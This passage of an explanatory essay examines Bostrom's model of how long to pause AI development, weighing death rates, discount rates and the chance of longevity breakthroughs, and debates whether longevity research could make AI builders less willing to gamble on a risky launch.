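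This works only if the death rate itself falls by 90%. A treatment that only slowed ageing would not lower an 80-year-old's current risk of death. If that risk stayed at 5% a year, the chance of living another 45 years would be about one in ten. Young people could wait 50 years, but old people would also need a treatment that made them biologically younger.

Bostrom also calculates what happens if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year, the rate he expects after a successful launch, as soon as developers have a system they could deploy. With a 3% discount rate, he finds that the best pause becomes longer, "but not dramatically so", partly because most of the safety progress comes early in the pause and partly because people who discount the future are impatient for the better life he assumes superintelligence would bring. Halving the discount rate to 1.5% makes the best pause longer, especially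 if the starting risk is very high.

A simpler calculation shows the effect of discounting. If safety progress is a steady 10% a year and life after the launch is twice as good, the drop in deaths lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 14.1 at a 3% discount rate, and from 7.7 to 19.4 at 1.5%. People would already have long lives, so their reason to launch would be to improve them. Bostrom notes that this could be reason enough to launch eventually even if nobody died.

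### How likely a breakthrough would have to be

One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is to lengthen lives without superintelligence. The commenter wrote that Bostrom models safety progress in four phases and eight scenarios, but gives other routes to longer life only a short discussion and a check on what would change if they worked. His main tables therefore in effect assume that the chance of a breakthrough is close to zero. A defender of the paper replied that Bostrom had addressed this. The commenter answered that Bostrom had worked out what would follow from a breakthrough, but not whether to expect one.

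Bostrom agreed, without giving a number, that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best timelines, but said technical progress on longevity had been slow. He hoped AI might speed it up before full superintelligence arrives, and considered this another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

The objection is fair, but when a breakthrough might come matters more than how likely it is. In the case with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, people would launch after 9.4 years if they expected no breakthrough. Suppose they will learn in year 10 whether a new treatment cuts the death rate by 90%. Even a 1% chance that it does would justify waiting the extra seven months, because if it works, they could safely wait many more years. If they won't learn until year 15, the chance has to be above about 62%, since many people would die in the meantime. These figures use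 Bostrom's high death rate. At today's rate, the best launch date is about 20 years away, so people would lose nothing by waiting 15 years to find out.

### Longevity research as a way to reduce haste

Some people want to fund longevity research partly so that AI builders will feel less rushed. In a forum post, someone entering the field argues that a builder who expects to die within decades has little to lose by taking a dangerous gamble that could add centuries to their life. If human scientists were already extending life steadily, the same builder would lose much more in a catastrophe and need AI less. The writer does not want safety researchers to switch fields, but thinks people suited to medicine should consider the idea.

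The author also raises several objections. Nobody has asked AI builders whether they want longer lives, or whether money, status and the thrill of discovery matter more to them. Success could extend the careers of people who make AI more powerful, or encourage them to build it faster to secure further gains. The plan would probably not help if general AI arrived within ten years.

The timing objection is serious, since rentosertib alone may need another three or four years of testing and treats only one disease. Extra decades of life would also barely reduce the risk that a selfish builder accepts in Bostrom's simplest model. With 40 years left to live, the builder would accept a 97% risk of death, and with 80 years left, a 94% risk. To make such a person cautious, researchers would have to offer centuries of life, or the builder would have to discount the distant future.

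There is little evidence that fear of death drives the AI race. Another writer who proposed curing ageing first admitted to speculating, and suspected that people hide their wish to live forever because the subject is taboo. A supporter of brain preservation doubts that fear of death is hurrying the heads of the leading companies, since they are middle-aged and can expect to live for decades more. Money and power seem likelier motives. But the same writer notes that "people are dying" is a much more attractive public argument against slowing down than "we want control", so better treatments could weaken the argument even if they did not change what the companies want.
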